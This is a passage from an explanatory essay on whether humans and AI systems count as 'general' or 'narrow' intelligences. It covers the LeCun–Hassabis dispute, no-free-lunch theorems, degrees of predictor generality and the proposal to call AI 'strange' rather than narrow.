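The dispute became public in December 2025, when LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that human generality is an illusion, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. He said people "suck" at chess because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

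Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate, and Hassabis didn't claim that people can. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. He used "general" to mean that a system could, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and large AI models both qualify, because they are approximately Turing machines.

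A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows simple rules and has unlimited memory. It can carry out any calculation that any other computer can. A patient person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same by following a program's instructions one at a time. In principle, then, anyone could play chess as well as the best program by working through its code by hand. But if the program takes a trillion steps to choose a move, someone who completes one step per second would need about 32,000 years to do the same.

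Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they don't consider obvious, real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a good reply to the argument from Turing machines, which is also weak because being able to carry out any set of instructions is different from being able to learn what the instructions should be. An old home computer with enough added memory could also run any program, but nobody would call it a general intelligence before someone had written the programs.

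Hassabis's other argument is stronger. He pointed out that people invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is evidence about what people can do with limited time and memory. But Carlsen didn't invent chess, and no single person could design a 747, so part of the breadth Hassabis describes belongs to civilisation rather than to any individual, and civilisation has far more time and memory.

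LeCun thinks much of the disagreement is about words. He told Manyika that there was "a question of vocabulary" and that he objected to the word "general". He also said he had no doubt that machines would eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains. The wording matters to people other than researchers too. Sullivan (2025) points out in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* that AI companies have used their quest for AGI to attract investment and charm policymakers.

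Hassabis and LeCun disagree about whether people are general or specialised, but both thought language models lacked something that people have. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Hassabis said in January 2026 that the systems of the time were "nowhere near" AGI and might need one or two more breakthroughs. LeCun said that language models would never reach humanlike intelligence. Whether people count as "general" therefore doesn't settle how language models compare with them.

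### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun also has a mathematical argument. He told Manyika that a completely general intelligence is impossible because, by the "no free lunch" theorems, any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. David Wolpert published the first of these theorems in the 1990s.

A small case shows how they work. Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of eight inputs. There are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. A learner sees the answers for the first seven inputs and has to guess the eighth:

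0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, ?

Exactly two of the 256 rules fit the seven answers. One ends in 0 and the other in 1, although most people would guess 1. Any other seven answers would also fit exactly two rules, so whatever method a learner uses, its guess is right for exactly half of the 256 rules. If every rule is equally likely, no learner can expect to do better than someone tossing a coin.

Now suppose the inputs are eight rising temperatures, and the answer for each is 1 if a chocolate bar melts. A bar that melts at one temperature will also melt at any higher one, so only nine rules are possible: the bar can start melting at any of the eight temperatures or at none of them. A learner who guesses that the eighth answer will match the seventh is right for every rule except the one where the bar first melts at the eighth temperature. A learner who guesses the opposite is right only for that rule.

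Averaged over all 256 rules, the two learners are equally good. This average hides the difference between them because it includes 247 rules that no chocolate bar follows, such as melting at 20 degrees, staying solid at 30 and melting again at 40.

Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes when a related theorem, about searching for the best input, applies. When all the problems in a set are equally likely, every search method does equally well only if shuffling the answers of any problem produces another problem in the set. Shuffling the chocolate bar's answers usually produces an impossible bar. Igel and Toussaint say the sets of problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

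Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about data in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Data with a pattern has a short description, as "a thousand zeros" describes a thousand digits. Random data almost never does. The chance that a random string can be produced by a program at least k bits shorter than the string is at most 2^(1−k), or about one in a million for k = 21. Averaging over all possible problems therefore means averaging almost entirely over problems with no pattern to learn.

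Real data is far from random. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the correct labels in many real data sets far more than random labels could be compressed. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still learned to predict the labels, although the images looked nothing like photographs. Networks seem to be biased towards simple patterns, and that bias is useful in many unrelated fields.

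Wolpert does not think the theorems imply that all problems are equally likely. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), he describes that assumption as a tool for proving other results. But he warns that pointing out that the world has structure doesn't show which learning method to use. A method works only if its assumptions match the problems it is used on. The learner who expects the eighth answer to match the seventh does well with chocolate, but would do badly with a light that alternates between on and off at each step.

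The No Free Lunch theorem rules out a learner that beats guessing on every conceivable problem, but not one that can learn nearly everything people care about. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* gives the example of an AI that produces brilliant scientific papers in every field every few minutes, which the theorem would allow.

In a version of the argument based on energy, Goldfeder and colleagues say that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This would be decisive if every task had to be learned separately. But what a system learns for one task can be useful for others, as when Llama 3.1 uses the same neurons to add numbers and to count months. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. How far one system can spread its resources therefore depends on how much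 its tasks have in common, which the theorem does not establish.

### More and less general predictors

Chollet used the same theorem in 2017 to argue that general intelligence does not exist. He wrote that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) that humans solve a much more general problem than an octopus does, "which is why we can walk on the Moon and the octopus can't".

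Yudkowsky explains degrees of generality with methods for predicting coin flips. One method always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from the flips so far:

probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 probability of heads on the next flip. A person can also notice patterns in the order of the flips, which the rule ignores.

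| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | Heads, tails, tails, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 73% | Right from the first flip | Always badly wrong | Never finds the pattern |
| Laplace's rule | Close after a dozen or so flips | Soon close | Settles at about one third for every flip |
| Person looking for patterns | Roughly right after some flips | Roughly right after some flips | Soon predicts nearly every flip |

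Of the three, the fixed method predicts the first coin best, just as a chess engine plays chess best. But each predictor further down the table can handle more kinds of sequence. None of them would beat guessing if every sequence were equally likely. In a world with patterns, it still makes sense to call the person more general than Laplace's rule, and Laplace's rule more general than the fixed method.

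### What "narrow" would then mean

A critic of language models could accept LeCun's view and say that language models are narrow and so are people. The comparison with brains would no longer be an objection, because the critic would have accepted its conclusion. But calling a language model narrow would then mean very little. Whether the word still separates a chess engine from a person depends on the standard for being general:

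| Standard for "general" | Chess engine | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does well in every environment a computer could simulate | No | No | No |
| Could learn anything computable, with unlimited time, memory and data | No | Yes, according to Hassabis | Yes, according to Hassabis |
| Can do or learn a wide range of the tasks people care about | No | Yes | Does many; lasting learning is weaker |

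By the first standard, everything is narrow. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 300 yes-or-no facts has to cover about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no physical system could store an arbitrary rule of this kind. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, but the same is true of any machine that anyone could build.

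Few people use "general" to mean mastery of every cognitive task. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude that requirement, because no individual can meet it.

A critic who calls people narrow also gives up the main conclusion the label was meant to support, that we needn't worry about superintelligence. In 2021, Acemoglu dismissed such worries partly by describing AI as narrow. But if people are narrow too, then narrow minds built nuclear weapons, and a narrow AI isn't necessarily harmless. Goldfeder and colleagues accept something close to this when they say that AI doesn't need to be general to be powerful.

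Goldfeder and colleagues argue that this is more than a dispute about words, because researchers who believe that humans are general may aim to copy humans and neglect useful tasks that humans can't do. That is a sensible warning about goals, but it doesn't require anyone to call people narrow. Goldfeder and colleagues also still need a way to distinguish people from chess engines. They write that humans can accomplish or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", and they call this adaptability. Separating adaptable people from chess engines in this way is much the same as calling people general and chess engines narrow.

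The critic could instead say that language models are narrower than people. That would be a substantial claim, and the critic would have to support it by comparing what each can do and learn.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with LeCun that people have a limited range. Humans would fail at nearly all their goals in the deep sea, in interstellar space or at the centre of a star. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel think every intelligence is narrow in some ways and general in others, with no sharp break between the two. Alexander holds a similar view.

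They suggest describing AI as "strange" instead. A familiar intelligence resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it does it. A strange intelligence combines strengths and weaknesses in ways we wouldn't expect from a person. GPT-5 is a good example, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories.

Image classifiers show how an unfamiliar process can lead to unfamiliar mistakes. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Critics have taken these mistakes as proof that classifiers don't understand anything, but people make strange mistakes too, as with the Müller-Lyer illusion, and nobody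 concludes from optical illusions that people lack general intelligence.

On this view, a single absurd error or excellent test score is weak evidence of whether a system is narrow or general. An IQ test may indicate something about a person's other abilities because abilities tend to be correlated in people, but they might not be correlated in the same way in a machine.

"Strange" can't replace "narrow", because it describes a different property. A chess engine and a language model are both strange, but the language model is much less narrow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel want to abandon the usual sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, but they still say that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. That claim is justified, because how the tasks are weighted hardly matters when the gap is that wide. They regard chatbots as more general than typical narrow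 AI but arguably still considerably narrower than people, depending on how someone divides up the tasks.

A defender of AI could also excuse any failure as merely strange. Chilson and Schwitzgebel limit their claim to errors "on their own", so a long run of failures at related tasks would still be evidence of a real gap. They don't say how many failures it would take. Their view implies that machines need more thorough testing than people. Someone who hires a lawyer can assume that the lawyer can count the chairs in a room, but a language model's success in a law exam doesn't justify the same assumption.
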